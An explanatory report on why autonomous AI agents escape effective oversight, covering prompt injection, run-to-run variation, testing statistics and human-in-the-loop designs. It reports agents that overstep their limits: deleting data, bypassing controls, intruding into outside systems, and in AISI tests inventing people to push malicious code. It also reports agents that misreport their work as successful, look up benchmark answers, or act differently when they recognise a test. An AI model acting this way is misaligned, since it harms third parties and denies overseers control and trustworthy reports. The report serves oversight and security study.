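# Oversight gaps in non-deterministic AI agents that act without a human in the loop

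## AI agents and the argument about their oversight

An AI agent is a language model running inside a software loop that lets it choose and carry out actions towards a goal. It can run commands, change files, send email or pay an invoice, whereas a chatbot using the same model only produces text for a person to read. Businesses began deploying agents in larger numbers from late 2023, when OpenAI gave developers a way to connect its models to other software. Deployment increased further after late 2024, when Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for such connections. The World Economic Forum (2025) reported that by September 2025 companies were quickly moving agents from prototype into production, in functions from customer service to finance.

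Agents are useful largely because they can work without constant supervision. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six government cyber agencies from five countries describe systems that pursue loosely specified objectives, make long-term plans and run without continuous human intervention. Security practitioners (the people who defend organisations' computer systems, and the companies that sell to them) see this autonomy as a problem. The usual controls are designed for either predictable software or accountable people, and practitioners argue that agents are neither.

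### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a bug that charges some customers sales tax twice. The agent's model works through a harness, the ordinary software that passes it information, executes its actions and enforces settings. The harness first assembles a context and sends it to the model as text. The context contains the goal, the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool the model may use, and perhaps notes from earlier sessions.

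The model also returns text, in this case a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool (run the test suite) and its arguments (only the tests for the checkout page). The model cannot run anything itself. The harness reads the request, checks it against any rules the operator has set, and then refuses it, pauses for a person's approval, or executes it. Here it runs the tests, two of which fail, and adds the failure messages to the context. The model then receives the original goal and everything that has happened since, and requests the next action, perhaps opening the file that holds the tax calculation. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of a tool call, or the harness reaches a limit on time or money. The whole process, from instruction to stop, is called a run.

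The model chooses each tool call based on the last result instead of following a sequence written in advance, so a small early difference, such as which file it opens first, can lead two runs down different paths. But ordinary code always handles a proposed call before it takes effect, and many of the controls on agents are applied at that point.

The loop is vulnerable because it feeds the model everything as text, including the developer's goal and the content of a bug report submitted by a stranger. In prompt injection, an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. The bug report might include a line telling the reader to email the company's passwords to an outside address before starting work. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls this indirect injection and separates it from direct injection, in which the user types the malicious instruction.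 The survey cites EchoLeak, a mid-2025 exploit in which specially written emails could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. The underlying problem is that language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data, as noted in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026), an account of an industry briefing to which more than 40 security executives contributed.

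### Neither a script nor an employee

Companies automated work long before AI agents existed, mostly with scripts. A programmer who automates a nightly stock report writes every step in advance. A colleague can read the steps before the script runs, and if something goes wrong, running it again on the same inputs usually reproduces the fault.

Employees are in some ways the closer comparison, since they improvise and no two of them handle a task identically. A manager can ask either an employee or an agent for an explanation, but only the employee has a job and a reputation to lose if it is false. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, describes agents that delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task went fine. He says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent "doesn't reliably understand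 the boundaries a human employee would take for granted".

ITPro's *Systems are deterministic, people are probabilistic* reported on a talk at the RSAC 2026 Conference by Dean Sysman, co-founder of the security company Axonius. Sysman said security teams have always treated computer systems as deterministic and people as probabilistic. He reasoned that teams can forecast what a system will do and plan their response, but nobody knows what a given person will do next. He argued that AI is both at once, which splits a team's attention, and advised treating it like a human when assessing and managing risk.

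Not everyone accepts the advice. SC Media, covering the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, quoted a speaker named McDaniel who complained that "we are anthropomorphizing these bits of math" and governing them wrongly as a result. McDaniel argued that organisations give agents keys to sensitive information much as they give people passwords, without asking what the agent is trying to do. The two positions are partly compatible, because an organisation can be as wary of an agent's next move as of a person's, which is Sysman's point, and still refuse it the standing trust that a person gets along with a password.

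People remain responsible for what an agent does, although the comparison with employees can suggest otherwise. In IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, rejects talk of "rogue" models. She argues that an agent is not rogue just because nobody can predict its exact steps, and that the people in charge of it are responsible. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomous operation as a defence, according to a legal analysis cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *The CISO's New Liability Problem*. The organisation that deployed the agent is therefore accountable, but no person decided on the particular act or had the chance to reconsider it. A court can assign blame for a payment afterwards, but that does not prevent the agent from making it.

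### Two agents with real authority

A coding agent can take a bug from a software team's backlog, write a fix, run the tests and deploy the result to the live system. Information Security Buzz describes nearly this arrangement and points out that the agent can bypass human validation entirely unless someone restricts it. If the fix is bad, the team can usually restore the previous version of the code, but it may not be able to recover customer records that the bad version overwrote.

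A purchasing agent reads stock levels, supplier prices and sales forecasts, and places orders. If a stock figure is wrong, it can order ten times too many parts, and the order may not look like a mistake because it is well-formed. Once the supplier has shipped the parts, the firm has to negotiate to reverse the order. Some firms have automated most of this work but kept a person for the final decision, which an agent that places orders itself removes. Chhabra and colleagues cite Toro, an American manufacturer whose AI system analyses tariffs and commodity prices and recommends purchases, leaving its operators the simple decision of whether to accept them.

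### The argument in four premises

An oversight gap is a class of consequential actions that no person or control would catch in time to prevent or repair the harm. Gaps depend on the type of action, so the same coding agent may have no gap when it edits a test file but a wide one when it alters a payments database. A mistake that the team can reverse before anyone relies on it is not a gap, even if nobody anticipated it.

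The practitioners' case that such gaps are now common runs as follows:

1. An agent's conduct varies between runs, so tests cannot certify what it will do next.
2. People cannot check its actions at the speed and volume at which it acts.
3. The substitutes for a person (permissions, automated checkers, logs and undo) each miss some harmful actions.
4. Organisations give agents consequential authority faster than they close these gaps.

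Therefore agents are taking consequential actions without effective oversight.

Different people make different parts of this argument, and several of them sell security products. The six agencies, which do not, endorse something close to the first three premises and part of the fourth.

The first premise is that agents are non-deterministic, meaning that they can act differently on separate runs that begin with the same instruction and settings. Vakulov (2026), in *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems*, uses this premise to distinguish agents from service accounts, the logins that conventional programs use. The agencies attribute the variation to randomness in the model and to changes in its context and surroundings. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that results varied on 18 to 46 percent of them, depending on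 the model. An agent can also reach the same result through different sequences of actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts this as a separate kind of inconsistency because it makes compliance harder to audit and changes the ways in which the agent can fail. A contributor to ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, concludes that people cannot reason about safety in systems that adapt and must test them continuously. This conclusion is milder than the premise might suggest, because it still treats tests as useful, even though they cannot certify the next run.

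On the second premise, the agencies say that agentic processes can outpace human monitoring, so that errors and malicious behaviour go unnoticed. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, has published a stronger claim about aerospace and defence work, saying that a strategy that relies on a person catching a 0.05mm deviation within a 10,000-line agent log "has already failed". Human attention is a problem as well as speed. People tend to defer to a machine's suggestions, which psychologists call automation bias, and tired reviewers defer more. Nir Valtman, chief executive of the code-security vendor Arnica, says in IBTimes UK's *Arnica* that overwhelmed reviewers "begin approving changes without meaningful review". By August 2026, TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) was reporting that companies would soon run thousands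 of agents and that human approval was not always the recommended safeguard.

A person might be able to manage the volume by reviewing only deployments, since most of a coding agent's tool calls open files and run tests. Permissions or an automated checker would then have to identify the deployments, including those that look like harmless commands, so the second premise depends on the third.

Permissions control which tools and data an agent may use, but they are a poor way to judge whether a given use makes sense. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent with broad access to company computers so that it can install security updates. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Automated checkers can examine the content of a request, but a clever attacker can word the request to get past them.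 Chhabra and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted their text succeeded 50 percent of the time against eight indirect prompt injection defences. The agencies also warn that logs of agents' work are long, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to find warning signs in them. Undo works only on reversible actions, and only after someone has noticed and stopped the agent. In a poll that ISACA previewed at RSAC 2026, 56 percent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

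The fourth premise is about pace. Wilson (2026), in *A live operational risk*, argues that AI governance exists on paper but is not enforced. Computer Weekly's *Generative and agentic AI in security* makes the narrower claim that many of the AI-backed tools security teams buy go into service faster than the controls needed to govern them. Nidhi Aggarwal, formerly chief product officer of the security company HackerOne, told Higgins, in *AI agents introduced added danger, insecurity in 2026*, that companies had gone from experimenting with agents to acting on them within about six months, without knowing how to adopt them safely. These are informed impressions, but the premise needs a comparison of how fast agents gain authority and how fast controls are put in place. A count of deployments does not measure authority, because a thousand agents that draft emails for people to send hold less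 of it than one that can pay suppliers.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from the third. Each substitute can miss some harmful actions without all of them missing the same ones. Suppose three controls each miss 20 percent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of those actions, or 0.8 percent. If they all miss the same actions, the figure is 20 percent. If each misses a separate 20 percent, the three together catch every harmful action. The third premise is true in all three cases, so it does not establish how many harmful actions would escape all the controls.

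Multiplying the controls' miss rates together can make a system look much safer than it is, because the controls may all miss the same event. The agencies give a reason to think that they sometimes will, in a scenario about a purchasing agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and, through it, gains use of everything the agent can reach. The permissions do not stop the fraudulent payments, since the agent is allowed to approve payments. The payments trigger no alert, and the logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent doing its usual work. Giving the agent too much access has therefore defeated several controls at once. The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

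The agencies recommend overlapping layers of controls, human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and, for now, using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They do not conclude that oversight of agents is hopeless. An organisation that followed their advice could accept the first three premises and still avoid the conclusion, because its agents would not take consequential actions without approval. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, about what organisations actually do.

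Recent incidents show that some AI agents have taken consequential actions without effective oversight. ITPro reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research. The news came out in September 2026, two months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ITPro, monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases. But those agents belonged to a leading AI developer, and the practitioners' claim also covers ordinary businesses. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that a company without good monitoring could easily fail to notice its agents doing unwanted things. He is probably right, but such a company would have no evidence either way. The broader claim therefore needs support from experiments with each control and records of how much authority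 businesses have given their agents.

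## Non-determinism and what testing can show

The practitioners' first premise is that agents vary between runs, and that tests therefore cannot certify what an agent will do next. The evidence for the variation is good, but the inference about testing is weaker, because a business can learn a great deal about a variable agent by running it many times, and even a perfectly repeatable agent would meet situations that nobody had tested.

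### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives a score to every token it knows, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, a setting that operators of many models can adjust. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose a coding agent could either run the tests or open a file, and the tokens that begin those two tool calls score 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the agent runs the tests 73 percent of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Most providers use a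 default temperature of 1, according to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026).

Small chances of divergence accumulate over a long run. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on agents that probe software for security holes, reports that two customers repeated a scan of unchanged code with an unchanged model and got different numbers of findings. The paper shows that if a run contains L random choices, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way twice, two runs match from start to finish with probability at most κ^L. With κ at 0.99 and 200 choices, the bound is 13 percent.

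The paper recommends taking choices away from the model, which lowers L, and treats lowering the temperature as a secondary measure. But in this example, halving either the number of choices or the chance of a mismatch at each choice raises the ceiling to about 37 percent. Whether the advice is right therefore depends on how much a lower temperature changes κ in practice. Two runs can also take different routes and still produce nearly the same report.

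Commercial models give different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model adds many numbers to score each token, so if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the sums can change which one scores higher. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where one order of additions yields "eggs" and another yields "butter".

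Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation in a model's answers to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on how many there are. A user's answer can therefore change with the number of requests other people send at that moment. Many engineers had blamed parallel processing, since the cores of a graphics chip may finish their work in a different order each time, but the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same numbers every time.

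The remedy is to add the numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, which makes the software somewhat slower. A member of OpenAI's community forum, summarising the lab's results in a thread also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, wrote that the modified software gave a single unique answer but took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26.

Rounding differences can have small or large effects. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, asked a commercial model the same 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero, and the numbers of correct answers stayed within 13 of each other. Between the first two runs, accuracy dropped on questions about time and rose on two other kinds, although the total number of correct answers fell by only one.

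Agents that work through many steps appear to vary more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each configuration ten times and found that greedy decoding (temperature zero) never reduced the spread between runs. For one model, lowering the temperature from 0.6 to zero increased the spread from 0.7 to 1.2 percent. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) offers an explanation for models that reason at length before answering: a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning.

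Sampling and rounding change what an agent does even when its input stays the same. In ordinary use the input changes too, even if the user types the same instruction. For example, the purchasing agent might read a new stock figure or give up on a supplier's website that loads slowly. To study the model alone, researchers have to keep these conditions fixed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* uses ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same request. *ContractBench* (2026) went further and gave its agents a simulated clock. With the temperature at zero and three runs of each task, most of the variation came from eight tasks, and the other 25 were essentially deterministic. The variable tasks put agents under pressure from expiring data or limits on how often they could make requests, both of which are common in live systems.

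Finally, the provider may change the model. A business that requests a model by its general name can receive a new version without changing anything itself. Requesting a fixed version, as *ContractBench* did, guards against this. The provider could still move that version to different hardware, however, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that a calculation that repeats exactly on one chip may give a different result on another. An update is more serious for testing than random variation in outputs, because it can change the failure rate of every copy of an agent at once and leave the business relying on results for a model it no longer uses.

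### Varying, unpredictable, unreliable or misaligned

Practitioners who call agents non-deterministic often conflate non-determinism with unpredictability and unreliability. A roulette wheel is non-deterministic, but a casino can forecast its takings quite well. A complicated program can be deterministic and still unpredictable, in that nobody knows what it will do with a new input until they run it. An agent is unreliable if it fails too often for its job, whether or not the failures vary. An agent that converted every euro invoice at last year's exchange rate would be repeatable and easy to predict, but unreliable because its conversions would be wrong.

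A misaligned agent, one that pursues something other than what its operator wants, may do so competently and in the same way each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* concedes that an agent could pass the paper's measurements while working towards goals that its user never intended.

Some evidence suggests that agents' mistakes are less random than "non-deterministic" implies. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* argues that agents fail at business tasks mainly because they misunderstand what a policy requires. On its account, retrying tends to produce the same wrong answer, and models from rival companies fail the same tasks in the same way. Toloka sells data and testing services for AI, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. But if the diagnosis is right, making agents' behavior repeatable would leave many of their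 errors unfixed.

### An agent with its randomness frozen

Suppose a company removes every source of chance by running a coding agent on its own hardware, fixing the model version, setting the temperature to zero and using software that always adds numbers in the same order. Whenever it gives the agent the report about customers who pay sales tax twice, along with the same files as before, the agent makes the same tool calls in the same order.

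Now somebody changes "charged" to "billed" in the report. The model's scores shift slightly, and if two actions were nearly tied, the agent may open the payments file first instead of the checkout page, which could lead to a different fix. The agent is still deterministic, because it will do the same thing every time it gets the new wording. But the test with the old wording did not show what the agent would do with the new one, and the company cannot test every wording.

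Real agents are sensitive to wording, although how much depends on the agent and the task. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University team rewrote each task in five ways that kept its meaning, adding the kinds of typos and abbreviations ordinary users write. The team then divided each agent's accuracy on the rewritten tasks by its accuracy on the originals. On GAIA, a set of general research questions that require web browsing and file handling, Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists ratios from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the best overall reliability score there had a ratio of 0.77, so it lost nearly a quarter of its accuracy when the tasks were reworded.

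OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. The researchers suggest that τ-bench limits the damage from a misreading because it allows few valid actions, whereas on GAIA a misread question can lead to the wrong web search and then to further errors. These agents were not frozen, so ordinary variation between runs probably caused some of the accuracy losses.

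Freezing an agent would still be useful. Engineers could reproduce a fault before trying to fix it, and could compare two versions without random variation between runs affecting the result. Investigators could also replay a past run, provided someone had recorded everything the agent read. The Princeton team describes an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. Freezing the agent would end this kind of unfairness by giving all five attempts the same answer, although two customers with the same case could still get different answers if they worded it differently.

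Determinism would not help with new inputs, changed data or bad aims, and it might make some attacks easier. If a malicious email worked on an agent once, it would work every time, so an attacker with a copy of the agent could test the email in advance. The Princeton researchers say that an agent may need a temperature above zero to reach its best accuracy, and that someone using an agent to brainstorm wants different answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against deterministic inference altogether.

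The first premise therefore overstates the role of randomness. Tests cannot certify an agent's next action, largely because its next input may be new. This problem would remain even if every agent were deterministic.

### What a run of successes can prove

Variation makes some familiar test results less reassuring than they look. A high success rate on each step, for example, may still be too low for a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a task needs 50 independent steps, the chance of getting them all right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent.

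Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. For an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of runs, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. Another measure, pass@k, gives higher scores because it counts the agent as successful if any one of the k attempts works. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can pick the best of eight drafts, but not to a company whose agent sends eight payments, because every payment has to be correct.

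Two quite different agents can also have the same average success rate of 90 percent. One succeeds every time on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds in all eight of eight attempts at a task, averages 90 percent across the tasks, and the operator can prevent the failures by not assigning it the task it cannot do. The other succeeds nine times in ten on every task. Its pass^8 is 43 percent, and withholding particular tasks would not make it reliable on the rest.

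Serious failures ought to be rare, so a tester may see none at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 runs, this chance is 5 percent when p is just under 1 percent. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 percent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The true rate could still be close to the limit, in which case an agent that performs 2,000 runs a day would fail about 20 times a day.

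| Test runs, all without failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Failures a day at 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But a company would need about 2.2 million runs without a failure to rule out more than one failure a year at this volume. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites a stricter target from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's aim of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm that rate by counting test flights, but the agency also requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, so it does not rely on test results alone.

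These calculations assume independence, which often doesn't hold for agents. An agent that makes a mistake at step 12 may notice and repair it at step 13, and the 60 percent estimate for the 50-step task would then be too low. In testing, the lack of independence usually makes results look more conclusive than they are. A tester who runs 30 tasks ten times each has 300 runs but only 30 tasks, and if the agent were deterministic, the nine repeats of each task would add no information.

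The calculations also apply only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. A clean record on invoices in English is weak evidence of how an agent will handle invoices in Polish, and weaker evidence of how it will handle an invoice that contains an attacker's instructions. Running the English invoices 10,000 times would tighten the statistical limit but would not make the test more representative.

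### Measured consistency

The Princeton study is the most detailed recent experiment on consistency. The researchers tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models do not offer that setting and ran on their defaults.

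The team scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores. A task on which all five runs agree scores 1, whether they all succeed or all fail. A four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. An earlier version of the study gave every split task a zero. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the team corrected the formula after readers pointed out the mistake. Figures from the earlier version are therefore not comparable with the corrected ones.

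Averaged over both sets of tasks, the 15 agents had consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87. GPT-5.5's results differed widely between the two sets. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that it completed 79.5 percent of τ-bench tasks, with a consistency score of 0.83. On GAIA, it answered 62.8 percent of tasks correctly, with a consistency score of 0.60. Given how the formula treats split results, that score means that between two-fifths and three-fifths of the GAIA tasks produced both successes and failures.

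An agent can be consistent without being accurate. The least accurate agent on GAIA answered 12.9 percent of questions correctly and had a consistency score of 0.84, the same as an agent that answered 79.2 percent correctly. It was consistent because it nearly always failed. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The researchers suspect that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary their approach more.

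The team also compared the actions agents took to reach a result, and found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but performed them in a different order. The order may not matter when an agent is looking up facts, but it matters a great deal if an agent backs up a file before deleting it in one run and deletes the file first in another.

Over the two years of models in the study, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well agents judge their own chances of success. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents did get better at obeying rules, and the newest models broke the fewest. But GPT-5.5 still broke at least one rule on about 6 percent of τ-bench tasks, as judged by another AI model. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across all the agents.

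Both sets of tasks are narrow, and the team ran each with a single harness. Running at zero temperature probably also made the agents look more consistent than they would be in many businesses, which will use a higher setting. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models will stop varying from run to run.

Even researchers still often test an agent only once. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of agents that fix software bugs, ran every configuration once in its main experiment and acknowledged that an agent might have fixed a given bug by chance. It then repeated part of the experiment to check. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* warns that a three-point improvement on a single run could be pure luck. The same caution applies to improvements that vendors announce.

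### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, found serious misconduct in 10 of 122 test runs. The agents' task was to break into a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop these models from carrying out cyberattacks. Across those 10 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

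In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's 122 runs covered seven models on two simulated networks, so the 8 percent that went badly wrong is an average across them, not the rate at which one agent fails when the same test is repeated. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and 17 of the actions that overstepped. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 35 runs and two of the actions, both in a single run (3 percent of its runs). By subtraction, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and the other five models in none of their 44.

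The instructions also differed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, although some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left accounts, files and public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. AISI says most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity.

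The incident is therefore poor evidence about how much one agent varies under fixed conditions. Measuring that would take many runs of one model with one prompt on one network, with everything reset between runs. The incident does show how easily a short test can miss serious misconduct. If Sol really did overstep in one run out of 35, and the runs were independent, a tester who ran it 20 times would have had a better than even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

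### When an agent recognises a test

Larger samples will not help if an agent behaves differently because it recognises a test. A thousand clean runs would show only how the agent acts when it believes it is being tested, and its failure rate in real use would remain unknown. Tests could understate that rate if the agent follows rules more carefully because it expects somebody to check, or overstate it if the agent breaks rules because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

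Mundane details can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA setup, it found that the file paths given to agents included the benchmark's name. Agents could also reach a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases they went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The team removed the name from the paths, took the answers out of the file and blocked the websites. Looking up answers is different from hiding bad conduct from a tester, but in either case a good result no longer indicates good performance elsewhere.

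AISI faced the opposite difficulty, because its agents may have mistaken real people for part of an exercise. AISI says that it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its analysis so far has given mixed results. If the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, its conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real. That should give a business little reassurance, since its own agents may be equally confused about which of their actions are real.

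Tests can also be wrong. The Princeton team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors, such as incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions, in the other 24. On the full set, an agent could solve a task correctly and still be marked as failing.

### Managing agents by statistics

A reasonable reply to the first premise is that businesses already depend on people and equipment that don't perform consistently. Shop assistants miscount change, so retailers budget for the losses. Large data centres constantly lose disks, so their operators keep several copies of everything. Both can plan for failures without being able to predict the next one.

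This reply refutes the strong version of the premise, that variation alone makes testing useless. But managing variation statistically works only under certain conditions, and agents do not always meet them.

Past test results predict an agent's failure rate only if future conditions resemble those of the tests. A retailer's losses change slowly, but a model update, a new supplier or a rearranged database can change an agent's failure rate overnight. The Princeton researchers therefore recommend repeating tests at regular intervals. Attackers are a harder problem because they look for the inputs on which the agent fails. A failure rate of one in 10,000 on ordinary emails does not protect against an attacker who has found the one email that works and can send it repeatedly.

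The losses have to be bounded. If a purchasing agent can spend at most £500 per order and makes 20 bad orders a day, the firm loses no more than £10,000 a day and can decide whether the savings are worth it. If the agent can spend any amount, a single bad order could lose more than years of good ones saved, and the average loss so far is a poor guide to future losses. The Princeton team left safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent.

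There also have to be enough observations, and someone has to notice the failures among them. A customer service agent that handles thousands of refunds a week soon builds up a record, but an agent that restructures a company's database twice a year never will, and it could do far more damage each time.

Disks in a data centre mostly fail separately, and a thousand employees would make different mistakes. But a company that runs 1,000 copies of an agent is running one model 1,000 times, so a misleading document that causes an error in one copy may cause the same error in all of them.

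The Princeton researchers suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial into live use, with higher minimums for agents that work without supervision. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for the person who checks its work. For a coding agent that edits test files, a few hundred representative runs might be enough, because its mistakes do little damage and are easy to reverse. For an agent that can alter a payments database, the same runs could not rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, so the company would need another way to stop or repair the failures that testing missed.

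## What counts as a human in the loop

Where testing leaves too much risk, the obvious remedy is a person who can stop the failures the tests missed. Companies call this keeping a human in the loop, but the phrase can cover anything from a developer who reads every command to a manager who receives a weekly summary. The practitioners conclude that agents act without effective oversight, but judging that claim requires a clearer idea of what the person can see and do.

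### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop if a person must approve an action before it takes effect. A human is on the loop if the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. A human is out of the loop if nobody approves or watches while the agent acts, and people see the results later or not at all.

| Human's position | When the person can act | What the person can see | If the person does nothing |
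|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Before the action | The request, and whatever context the harness displays | The action does not happen |
| On the loop | While the agent works | Actions as they happen or just afterwards | The agent carries on |
| Out of the loop | After the run, if at all | Results, logs or complaints | The result stands |

The last column matters most in practice. If an approver goes to lunch, the agent waits and the company loses an hour, whereas an agent that is only being watched keeps working when the watcher leaves. Even an attentive watcher can prevent only harm that takes longer than noticing it and reacting. If an agent is wrongly overwriting 10,000 records one by one, a stop button may save most of them, but it can't stop a single payment that takes a second.

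These positions describe individual actions, so one run can include all three. A purchasing agent might look up stock levels with nobody watching, order £200 of screws while a buyer follows on her screen, and wait for her approval before ordering a £40,000 machine. If the company said this agent had a human in the loop, that would be true only of the machine order. Giving an agent a task also doesn't count as approving what it does. A developer who types "fix the tax bug" has chosen the goal but hasn't approved the change that the agent later deploys.

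Humans can oversee an agent effectively even when they are out of the loop. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) counts reversing a faulty decision as one form of oversight. If an agent approves invoices all week and the bank pays them on Friday, a clerk who checks them on Thursday can still reverse faulty approvals before the bank pays.

### No approver, no watcher or no owner

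When people say there is no person behind an agent, they may mean that no one approves its actions, no one watches it, or no one owns it. The owner is accountable for the agent and decides whether it should run and what it may access or change.

An agent that compiles a stock report every night may have an owner but no approver or watcher, and that is usually fine. An agent can also have approvers but no owner. Suppose an engineer builds an agent and then leaves the company. The agent keeps posting its requests in a team's chat channel, where whoever is free clicks "approve" on each one. Nobody asks whether the agent still needs access to the customer database, or whether anyone still wants its work.

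The practitioners' argument is mainly about approvers and watchers, and adding either would not give this agent an owner. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that organisations define in their policies who owns an agent's risks and who is legally accountable for it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a team from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

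- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a response.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which requires her to be alert and free to act.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

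A person lacks causal power if they can only observe, or if they have only what the team calls pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An option can be unattractive and still be real. For example, halting a whole production line is expensive, but a person who can do it has causal power over the line.

Self-control can fail without any fault in the overseer's character. The team gives the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

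Ordinary work pressures can also distort an overseer's intentions. A developer who must ship a feature by Friday has a reason to approve her own agent's deployment, and a reviewer who must file a report every time he overrides the system may let doubtful actions through. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that designers may not be able to keep out overseers with bad intentions, but can make good intentions more likely by making the job more satisfying.

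Too little time weakens oversight by undermining the other conditions, so time is not a separate condition on this account. A reviewer with five seconds cannot learn enough to judge a database change. If she has only a fraction of a second to cancel it, she may also lack the causal power to stop it.
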